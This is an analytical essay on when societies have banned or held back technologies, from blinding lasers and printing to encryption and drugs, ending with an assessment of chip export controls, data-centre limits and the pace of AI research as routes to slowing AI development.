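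A fairly small laser can permanently damage a person's eyes from a great distance. By the early 1990s several armies were developing laser weapons that could do this. A Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to disable enemy optical equipment but could also have blinded anyone looking through it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. They argued that permanently blinding people was cruel and militarily unnecessary. The American government at first opposed a ban but changed its mind in 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled the army's laser that October. In the same month, governments added a protocol banning the weapons to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol took effect in 1998.

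The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, range-finders that injure eyes by accident, or weapons aimed at cameras and sensors. Sandberg says that armies have developed dazzlers and anti-sensor lasers, which may partly get around the ban, but that interest in the prohibited weapons seems low. The Red Cross called the agreement "an historic step for humanity" and said it was the first time governments had banned a militarily interesting weapon before its use in battle since they outlawed exploding bullets in 1868.

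Sceptics object, largely correctly, that armies lost very little when blinding lasers were banned. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or suitable goggles can defeat it, while a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Armies may also still use lasers for most useful purposes, such as guiding bombs and jamming sensors. This explains why the ban was easy to agree and has needed so little enforcement. But the weapons had some value, since they attracted buyers and developers before the ban. The case shows that a ban can come early enough to prevent an industry from forming, at least when the military advantage is small.

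### Other cases

Challenge trials can show whether a vaccine works within about two months, since researchers don't have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. Scientists have used them for malaria, cholera, influenza and many other diseases. AI Impacts estimates that they could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months if the preparations had been complete by July 2020. It estimates that this would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives, assuming the pandemic's total American losses were spread evenly over 25 months. Comparing deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic instead gives only 20,000 lives. Neither method is precise. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that put the possible gain at one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

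Pfizer and Moderna could have earned billions of dollars more by launching their COVID-19 vaccines earlier. The ethics boards that must approve challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, would not have shared in that gain. Congress required these boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including one in which doctors had left black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. AI Impacts argues that a board has a strong reason to be cautious because it gets the blame if volunteers die but little credit if a vaccine arrives early. Researchers did not run a COVID-19 challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines. The length of the resulting delay depends on how quickly anyone could have prepared a safe dose of the virus.

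In 1973 the United States banned civil, but not military, supersonic flight over land. The ban lasted more than half a century and discouraged companies from designing a successor to Concorde. Because it restricted speed rather than noise, it also gave engineers little reason to make quieter aircraft. High fuel costs would have limited supersonic travel even without the ban. In early 2025 the start-up Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban and limit noise instead.

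Treaties ban both biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors had confirmed by 2023 that all the stockpiles declared by member countries had been destroyed. The ban did not stop Syria from using nerve gas in 2013, but Sandberg judges that chemical weapons could be far more widespread than they are. They were also easier for modern armies to give up because they are less useful against soldiers with masks and protective suits than against civilians.

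Another treaty, from 1977, bans the hostile use of environmental modification. The United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam to wash out its enemy's supply routes. Sandberg points out that the method was unreliable and that nobody has made weather a useful weapon since, so the treaty may have banned something that would have failed anyway.

Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that can have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but they use only one form of each. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape immune systems, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such cells, wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought the capability was at least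 a decade away. Mirror bacteria are one of the easier technologies to give up, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell, and because no company depends on them yet.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions, are much harder to hold back. Governments have discussed international rules for them in Geneva for more than a decade, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. The talks are held under the same convention as the ban on blinding lasers, but the military stakes are far higher. Armies already use weapons with some autonomy, and jamming gives them a reason to add more, since a drone that chooses its own target does not need a radio link to a pilot. A software update may be enough to give a drone this ability, and an inspector looking at the drone would see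 no difference.

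## Bans that failed, and what the whole record can prove

Governments have failed to hold back many technologies, usually because people could copy them cheaply, make them in secret or carry them across a border. The standard examples are the printing press, industrial machinery, encryption and drugs. Some of these bans had more effect than people now remember, and one famous ban may never have existed.

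### The printing press

Barnett and colleagues write that Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to limit the press through licensing and censorship, but could not curb the growth of Protestantism. The harshest attempt came in January 1535, when King Francis I of France banned all printing on pain of death after Protestants put up posters in Paris attacking the Mass. He suspended the ban in February. French censors then concentrated on particular books, but exiles in Geneva printed these and smuggled them into France. By the early 1560s about a tenth of the French were Protestants.

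So rulers could not control what people read. But most of them never tried to do without the press, because they used it to print their own laws and prayer books. England was quite successful at confining presses to a few towns. Queen Mary gave the London Stationers' Company a near-monopoly on printing in 1557, and a decree of 1586 restricted presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge. The system collapsed during the civil war of the 1640s, but Parliament restored it in 1662 and let it lapse only in 1695. Within about a year printers had set up in Bristol and Shrewsbury. The law had kept presses out of most English towns for most of a century.

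People who think bans can work have often cited the Ottoman ban on printing, but it may never have existed. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims in the empire did without the press for more than two centuries. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces this story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claim unfounded. Sandberg considers the ban highly debatable, though his starting date of 1423 must be a slip, because Gutenberg had not yet printed anything.

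Ottoman Muslims did start printing late. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first Turkish-Muslim press in 1727, with the support of Sultan Ahmed III. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists the rival explanations for the delay: decrees by the sultans, opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes Schwartz, who objects to asking why the Ottomans did not print because scholars who ask this still expect print to revolutionise a society. If there was no ban, neither side can use the case as evidence about bans. The late start still counts against the idea that every society quickly adopts a powerful technology.

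### Industrial machinery

From 1695 the British Parliament passed a series of laws to keep new machines, and later the people who could build them, in the country. By about 1800 offenders risked a year in prison and a fine of £200 for exporting a banned machine or £500 for recruiting skilled workers for a foreign employer. Officials made some arrests, and several French recruiters clearly feared being caught.

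But a skilled worker could carry a design in his head. Samuel Slater, who had learnt cotton spinning in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America in 1789 disguised as a farm hand. The next year he had copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Others smuggled the machines themselves, in parts or under false descriptions. Three Nottingham lacemakers reputedly took a lace machine to Calais in 1816. By 1832 a manufacturer who toured France and Belgium put the number of lace machines there at about 2,000, compared with about 4,000 in the English East Midlands in 1829.

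Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that smugglers charged 15 to 20 percent of a machine's value to get it to northern France. The ban therefore worked roughly like an export tax of that size, which a foreign manufacturer could afford if the machine was good enough.

Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machines until 1843, although the MP Joseph Hume thought it would be wiser to export the machines and keep the workers. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) shows, using records from the Board of Trade, which administered the ban, that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Between 1825 and 1843 the board received 2,098 applications to export machines and refused only about a tenth. British industry was also divided, since machine-makers wanted to sell abroad while textile firms feared foreign competition.

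Barnett and colleagues are right that the ban did not keep industry in Britain. It is harder to say how long the ban delayed other countries, because Britain and France were at war for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. Even a temporary barrier can change who ends up with an industry. The wars shielded some French regions from British yarn, and 30 years later firms in the regions that had built the most spinning capacity were still more productive than others.

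### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and let companies freely export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A program that tried a million keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 13 days. It would need about 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key, the length American customers could have.

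In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Supporters later exported its source code as a printed book, which the export controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give officials access to the keys. Hardly anyone bought it. Sandberg attributes the failure of the export controls to how easily people could copy code and to the growth of online trade.

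Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers. Its efforts to restrict encryption also lasted longer than the five years they report. The Clipper chip failed quickly, but the export limits survived until January 2000, more than eight years after PGP appeared. Large American companies obeyed the limits during those years, so most of their foreign customers got weak encryption whatever hobbyists were using. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into falling back on the old export-grade codes.

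### Drugs

Most countries have banned heroin, cocaine and LSD for decades, but the UN estimates that about 316 million people used some drug other than alcohol or tobacco in 2023. A laboratory can be small enough to hide, buyers will pay a lot, and when the police arrest one dealer, another can take over the customers.

The bans worked much better against scientists. By the mid-1960s researchers had published more than a thousand papers on LSD, many of them about its use in psychiatry. The research almost stopped after governments banned the drug, and it has revived only as attitudes to psychedelics have softened. Chemists working illegally kept innovating. Sandberg mentions "designer drugs" that evade the wording of the law and a new way of making fentanyl. He concludes that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technologies themselves. Scientists and companies work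 in the open and depend on funding and a good reputation, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists recreational drug development among its plausible but uninvestigated cases of restraint. That is reasonable, since no large pharmaceutical company openly tries to invent better recreational drugs. The same drug laws can therefore count as a failure or a success, depending on whether one looks at drug use or drug development.

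### Cars

Britain restricted cars before anyone had built a practical one. According to Public Record Office Victoria, Parliament designed the Locomotive Acts of 1861 and 1865 for steam traction engines on farms and in industry. *The growth of motor traffic*, in Traffic in Towns, says instead that the aim was to protect the railways from steam coaches. Karl Benz built his first car twenty years after the 1865 act, which casts doubt on Emilio Kyprianou's claim, in a blog post for the Open University, that older transport industries were to blame because they feared the car.

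That act limited vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. An amendment in 1878 dropped the flag in most places but kept the walker. The same rules applied to a Benz three-wheeler imported in 1888, which made it of little use because it had to follow a pedestrian.

Traffic in Towns says the acts kept the car from taking root "for a few years". A new law raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour from 14 November 1896, and by 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. The delay was eight years at most, and probably less, because early cars were expensive and unreliable everywhere. The old rules survived while hardly anyone in Britain wanted a car. Once wealthy enthusiasts wanted one, they could point to France and Germany, where people were already driving.

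### When bans work

Sandberg concludes from a wide range of cases that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority can make and enforce the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers. The table applies these conditions to bans that worked and bans that failed.

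| Technology | Large, visible facilities? | Little demand? | One point of control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Nine countries have them |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | No known case |
| Cars in Britain, 1888–1896 | Yes, on the road | Yes, at first | Yes, Parliament | A delay of up to eight years |
| Online gambling, United States | No | No | Yes, the payment system | Slow growth for some years |
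| Industrial machinery | Partly | No | No | Failed |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | Failed, after slowing companies |
| Drugs | No | No | No | Failed against users |

A ban seems to need only one favourable condition to have some effect. American gamblers, for example, could easily reach foreign websites, so in 2006 Congress barred banks and card companies from processing the payments. Sandberg judges that some people got round this but that it prevented a large market from growing. Online betting boomed after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that states could legalise sports betting.

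A restriction with no single point of control can fail even when one government is fully committed to it. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, which included most work on embryonic stem cells. Private donors and several states paid for the work instead, and scientists abroad continued theirs.

Sandberg also counts digital audio tape as a success. The music industry kept recorders that made perfect copies away from most consumers. But by the late 1990s people were copying music with CD writers and MP3 files, so the industry had held back one product but not the ability to make digital copies. Secrecy orders on patents had a more lasting effect. The American government uses them for inventions that might harm national security, and they reduced later invention in the same areas even after officials lifted them.

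These conditions were bound to fit the record well, because Sandberg derived them from many of the same cases. A fair test would use them to predict what will happen to new bans. The conditions also leave out politics. Canada banned margarine from 1886 until 1949, apart from a few years around the end of the First World War, although it was easy to make and cheaper than butter. Dairy farmers wanted the ban and had votes. Sandberg notes that attempts to restrict a technology usually come from strong interest groups like this one. If no such group exists, a technology can spread until it is hard to stop. This is part of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but few people then know enough about it to try.

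### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They think restraint works only when a technology has good substitutes or its advantages are slow to arrive. Nuclear power and blinding lasers had good substitutes, and the advantages of cloning were slow to arrive. Spinning machines and strong encryption had no good substitute and were valuable at once, and the bans on them failed. File sharing also fits this explanation. Prosecutions did not end it, but Sandberg observes that innovation in it seems to have slowed since cheap streaming gave people a legal alternative.

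Most of these cases cannot really test the claim that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. Only a case in which such a technology was successfully prevented would contradict the claim.

| | People held it back | People did not hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, overwhelming advantage | Contradicts the claim | Fits |
| No such advantage | Fits | Fits |

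Drugs, for instance, give no country an economic or military lead, but the bans on them failed because individual people want them so much. That does not contradict the claim, but it shows that a technology can be hard to ban even if it gives no decisive advantage.

Drago's objection that no case could refute the claim is only partly fair. Anyone could have worked out in 1997 that a cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, so the argument about cloning could have been made before anyone knew that people would refrain from it. But the claim sets no threshold for "overwhelming" and no deadline, so whenever people have held back a technology, defenders of the claim can say that not enough time has passed.

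A version that evidence could refute would fix both in advance. When a technology becomes feasible, one would ask independent experts two questions:

1. Within ten years, would it raise a country's output by at least 10 percent, or let the country defeat an equally strong rival?
2. Could any existing technology do the same job for no more than twice the cost?

If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the prediction is that at least half of the countries able to build the technology will be using it within 20 years, whether or not it is legal. Choosing these numbers before the outcome is known matters more than their exact values.

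Nuclear weapons are probably a counterexample to this version. Twenty years after Hiroshima, only five countries had them, though considerably more could have built them. Barnett and colleagues could answer that an American promise of protection was a cheap substitute, but then they would have to count such promises as substitutes for future technologies too.

The claim is safer if it is only that *somebody* will build the technology. No technology in the historical record clearly contradicts that version, but few are relevant to it. Even the railway would miss the threshold for output if Fogel's estimate of less than 5 percent is right. Suppose that only five technologies have ever qualified, and that the world held back none of them. If the chance of holding back each one is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of holding back none of the five is (1 − p)^5. This stays above 5 percent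 until p reaches 45 percent, so five failures out of five are compatible with a fairly good chance of holding back the next technology. With 20 failures out of 20, the limit for p would be 14 percent.

### The cases that people forget

Any estimate of how often restraint succeeds also depends on which cases people remember. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, and says many need much more analysis. Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that even a survey like this may undercount such cases, because people remember new weapons and failed treaties but largely forget plans that nobody carried out. Few people now know that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material to scatter over an enemy, or that a Soviet committee rejected a national computer network called OGAS.

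People can forget even an established industry. Maas's later essay *Technically Lost* mentions printers in the medieval Middle East who used cast tin plates between the ninth and fourteenth centuries. Scholars rediscovered them only recently. Until then, people who wondered why Muslims were slow to print did not know about these centuries of printing.

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose people build 60 of 100 proposed technologies. If historians remember 90 percent of those built and 10 percent of the rest, they know of 54 built and 4 unbuilt. Restraint then seems to have occurred in 4 of 58 cases, or 7 percent, when the actual rate was 40 percent.

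More generally, let u be the true share of proposals left unbuilt, and let a and b be the chances that historians remember a built and an unbuilt one. The share that appears unbuilt is

ub / (ub + (1 − u)a)

With u at 40 percent and a at 90 percent, the result depends heavily on b.

| Unbuilt proposals that historians remember | Apparent share unbuilt |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 27% |
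| 90% | 40% |

The opposite error is to count every unbuilt technology as a case of restraint. If 25 of the 40 would never have worked, people held back only 15 of the 75 workable ones, or 20 percent. Some of those 15 may not have been worth the money. If that was true of nine, and all 60 of the built ones were worth the money, people held back 6 of the 66 worthwhile technologies, or 9 percent. The same 100 proposals can support figures from 7 to 40 percent.

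Both errors affect real lists. *Technically Lost* sets aside supposedly lost inventions that probably never worked, such as the mirrors with which Archimedes is said to have burned ships. Maas's examples of restraint need similar checking. One is the Japanese ban on firearms, although villagers there kept thousands of guns. Another is Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States carried out the plan in 1963 and it worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but heavy batteries and short range are at least as likely a cause.

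AI Impacts says it has investigated only three of the 14 cases of resisted technological temptation on its page. Lists like this can prove that restraint happens, but not how often, because people compiled them by looking for restraint.

To measure the rate, one would have to start from a list of proposals recorded before anyone knew their fate, because such a list includes the failures. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel later judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Most of those that hadn't were probably too difficult or too expensive, so most of the work would be finding out why each one failed.

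### Belief as a cause

What people expect of a technology can affect whether they build it. The English investors who wrongly thought Parliament had banned mechanical sawmills did not build them. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society, make the general point that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

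The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Making a new generation of chips requires machines, chemicals and software from many companies, and none wants to be ready years before the others. From the 1990s the industry therefore published roadmaps listing what each company should have ready and when. Moore came to call the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

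Sustaining Moore's law took a growing research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies paid for them partly because they expected their competitors to keep up with the law. A shared forecast can coordinate work, but the goal still has to be technically feasible. The industry also expected processor clock speeds to keep rising, but they levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

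Beliefs about rivals can be just as powerful, even when they are wrong. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and by the end of 1944 American intelligence had good evidence that there was no German bomb. The American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it because Germany had no bomb.

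The earlier two-player game shows how this can happen. With a shared harm of 9, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is less than 27 percent likely to build. If speeches about inevitability raise each side's estimate of that chance from 20 to 40 percent, both will build, even though the technology hasn't changed.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that belief in transformative AI creates this kind of pressure to be first. They trace the idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who asserted in 1983 that technology would reach a point where it transformed humanity beyond recognition. Ten years later he gave competition as another reason to expect this, arguing that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first. People who accept this argument have a reason to race, and their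 racing gives others more reason to believe it.

Fisher and Severini also suspect that the belief has influenced forecasts that look independent of it. In 2014 Bostrom used surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and only 31 percent of those asked replied to the more recent survey. People who take such machines seriously were more likely to attend and to answer. The criticism is fair, but AI has since advanced so fast that forecasters no longer need to rely on these surveys. Companies also have a reason to race besides the belief, because AI products earn money.

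A prophecy can also fail even when millions of people believe it. Drago points out that Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history while writing a pamphlet to bring it about, and that the global revolution never came. Marx's prediction, unlike Moore's, gave powerful opponents a reason to organise against it.

In psychology experiments published in 2012, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that lower speed limits were definitely coming and others that they were very likely but might still fall through. Participants who thought the limits were certain viewed them more favourably than a comparison group did, and those who thought they might fall through viewed them less favourably. Laurin later found a similar effect in San Francisco, where residents viewed a restriction on the sale of plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect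 than just before.

People can also become less willing to act when they think the outcome is certain. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes had people play an election game in which voting cost a little money. Players voted less often when a forecast showed that one side was very likely to win. If people respond to technology the same way, telling them AI is unstoppable would make them like it more and oppose it less, while telling them it is only likely could provoke resistance. But these experiments dealt with laws and elections, and people may react differently to a machine that could take their job.

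## Whether the development of AI can be slowed

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, in large industrial facilities, much as governments enrich uranium. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it as easily as an encryption program. The table compares AI with earlier technologies.

| Feature | Frontier AI | Closest earlier case | Restraint is |
|---|---|---|---|
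| Facilities | Training takes huge data centres; running a finished model takes far less | Uranium enrichment | Easier |
| Suppliers | One company makes the key machines, and about half a dozen lead in models | Cryolite from one mine | Easier |
| Public opinion | Most Americans are wary | Nuclear power | Easier |
| Substitutes | Weaker AI offers some of the same benefits | CFCs | Disputed |
| Military value | High | Nuclear weapons | Harder |
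| Profit along the way | Companies can sell each improvement | Industrial machinery | Harder |
| Copying | A finished model is a file | Strong encryption | Harder |

Governments have a better chance of slowing the development of the most advanced models than of withdrawing models people already use. Training a new model requires large facilities and depends on a small number of suppliers, while a released model is easy to copy.

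On Verfassungsblog, Maas lists three conditions that helped institutions drop earlier projects: long development without a profitable product along the way, a single owner, and public dislike. In 2022 he judged that AI met these conditions weakly or not at all. Since then AI has become far more profitable, although public dislike has also grown. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

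AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so the temptation to develop AI is stronger than in the organization's case studies. It also doubts that a taboo could work as it did in geoengineering, because so many researchers have already built careers in AI. Partial success might not be enough, because a single AI system might endanger everyone, whereas two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If so, confining such a system to nine countries, as with nuclear weapons, would be a failure.

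Whether AI has a substitute depends on the kind of AI. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from systems that humans can understand and control. He called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run models, and put the danger threshold not far beyond GPT-4. Companies have since gone well past that threshold, so a limit that would have kept new systems from being built in 2024 could now require people to give up products they use every day.

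### From chip-making machines to training runs

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses them to make most of the leading AI chips, and three other companies supply nearly all the fast memory those chips need. Developers install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. The largest sites draw around a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The research group Epoch AI tracks their construction from satellite images and building permits.

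A government can intervene at each of these stages. If it withholds chipmaking machines, a rival cannot easily expand production, but the chips the rival already has keep working for years. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of their own, which had not yet made a working chip. Restricting chip sales works faster, because developers need new chips for each generation of models.

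A limit on training runs takes effect immediately, but to enforce it, inspectors have to know what the computers are doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI and one updating a search engine may look alike. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and that inspectors repeat small parts of the declared training to check that it produces the same snapshots. Such checks have become harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which looks much like ordinary use from outside.

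Smugglers also took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, whose middle estimate was 140,000. If those 140,000 had all been Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and had been in one data centre, they could have trained GPT-4 in about five days, but they were scattered among many buyers.

Better algorithms weaken the controls without anyone breaking a law. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Copying an existing model avoids most of the work of developing one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a company can imitate a closed one by *distillation*, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers.

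### American chip controls and Chinese laboratories

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 35 percent of their theoretical speed, these would take almost two and a half years to train GPT-4.

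The threshold covers a single data centre or several networked to work as one, so a company might still rent smaller amounts in many unconnected places. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the effects are still to come.

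The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers early evidence, from unnamed sources, of how US restrictions affect Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, though it would benefit from looser rules. Its rival Z.AI has already been delayed. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

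The same report gives an example of how developers adapt. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets it perform like a model with two or three trillion.

One way to see whether controls have held China back so far is to measure how far its open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag as the time from the first day a public closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

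| Open-weight model | Company | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different measure, the length of task a model can complete, and estimated that open-weight models generally lag by about 4.4 months.

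So four years of chip controls have not left the best Chinese models years behind. Chips can't be the only constraint, since Amazon can buy as many American chips as it likes and its model was further behind than Moonshot's. But nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the figures do not show that the controls failed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may be longer.

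The controls have been inconsistent too. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to fall just within the first limits, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of them. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government moved applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could now grow to as much as nine months.

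The evidence so far suggests that these controls have delayed China by months. They were also meant to keep China behind the United States, and American companies kept building as fast as they could. Under an agreement covering every leading developer, China would not have faster-advancing models elsewhere to copy. The disputes over distillation suggest that followers depend partly on the leaders' progress, so a slowdown by the leaders alone would slow followers somewhat. It would also give followers time to catch up, after which they would have to do more of the research themselves.

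### Limits on building data centres

Local opposition, usually over electricity bills, water, noise or land, has stopped some data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. But technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and could often build elsewhere.

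In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data-centre complex called Project Blue. The developer continued the project outside the city limits, with a revised design that used less water. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause large data centres statewide until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Singapore paused the building of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because data centres were using so much of its electricity. Developers moved across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which became one of Asia's busiest data-centre markets. The Business Times mentions a report that one company there was running Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Singapore's pause had helped to create the rented capacity that the United States is now trying to close off.

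At present, such limits mostly change where companies build. They could slow AI more if many places adopted them at once, since sites with enough electricity are scarce. They also apply to data centres that store photographs as well as those that train frontier models.

### The case that time is short

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest tasks for public models at up to 27 hours.

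If the length of the tasks that AI models can handle doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. That factor was 3.3 at the old doubling time of seven months and is 10 at the current 3.6 months. At the current rate, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in a year. A one-year delay therefore postpones about three times as much growth in task length as it would have at the old rate. A laboratory four months ahead of another would have had models that could handle tasks 1.5 times as long at the old rate, compared with 2.2 times as long now.

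These figures come largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could limit how far AI speeds up its own development.

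AI has already sped up its own development considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with staff, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

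Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose that half of progress used to come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is

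A = √(E × L),

where E is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour. With E unchanged, tripling A takes nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, since the easiest ideas run out first.

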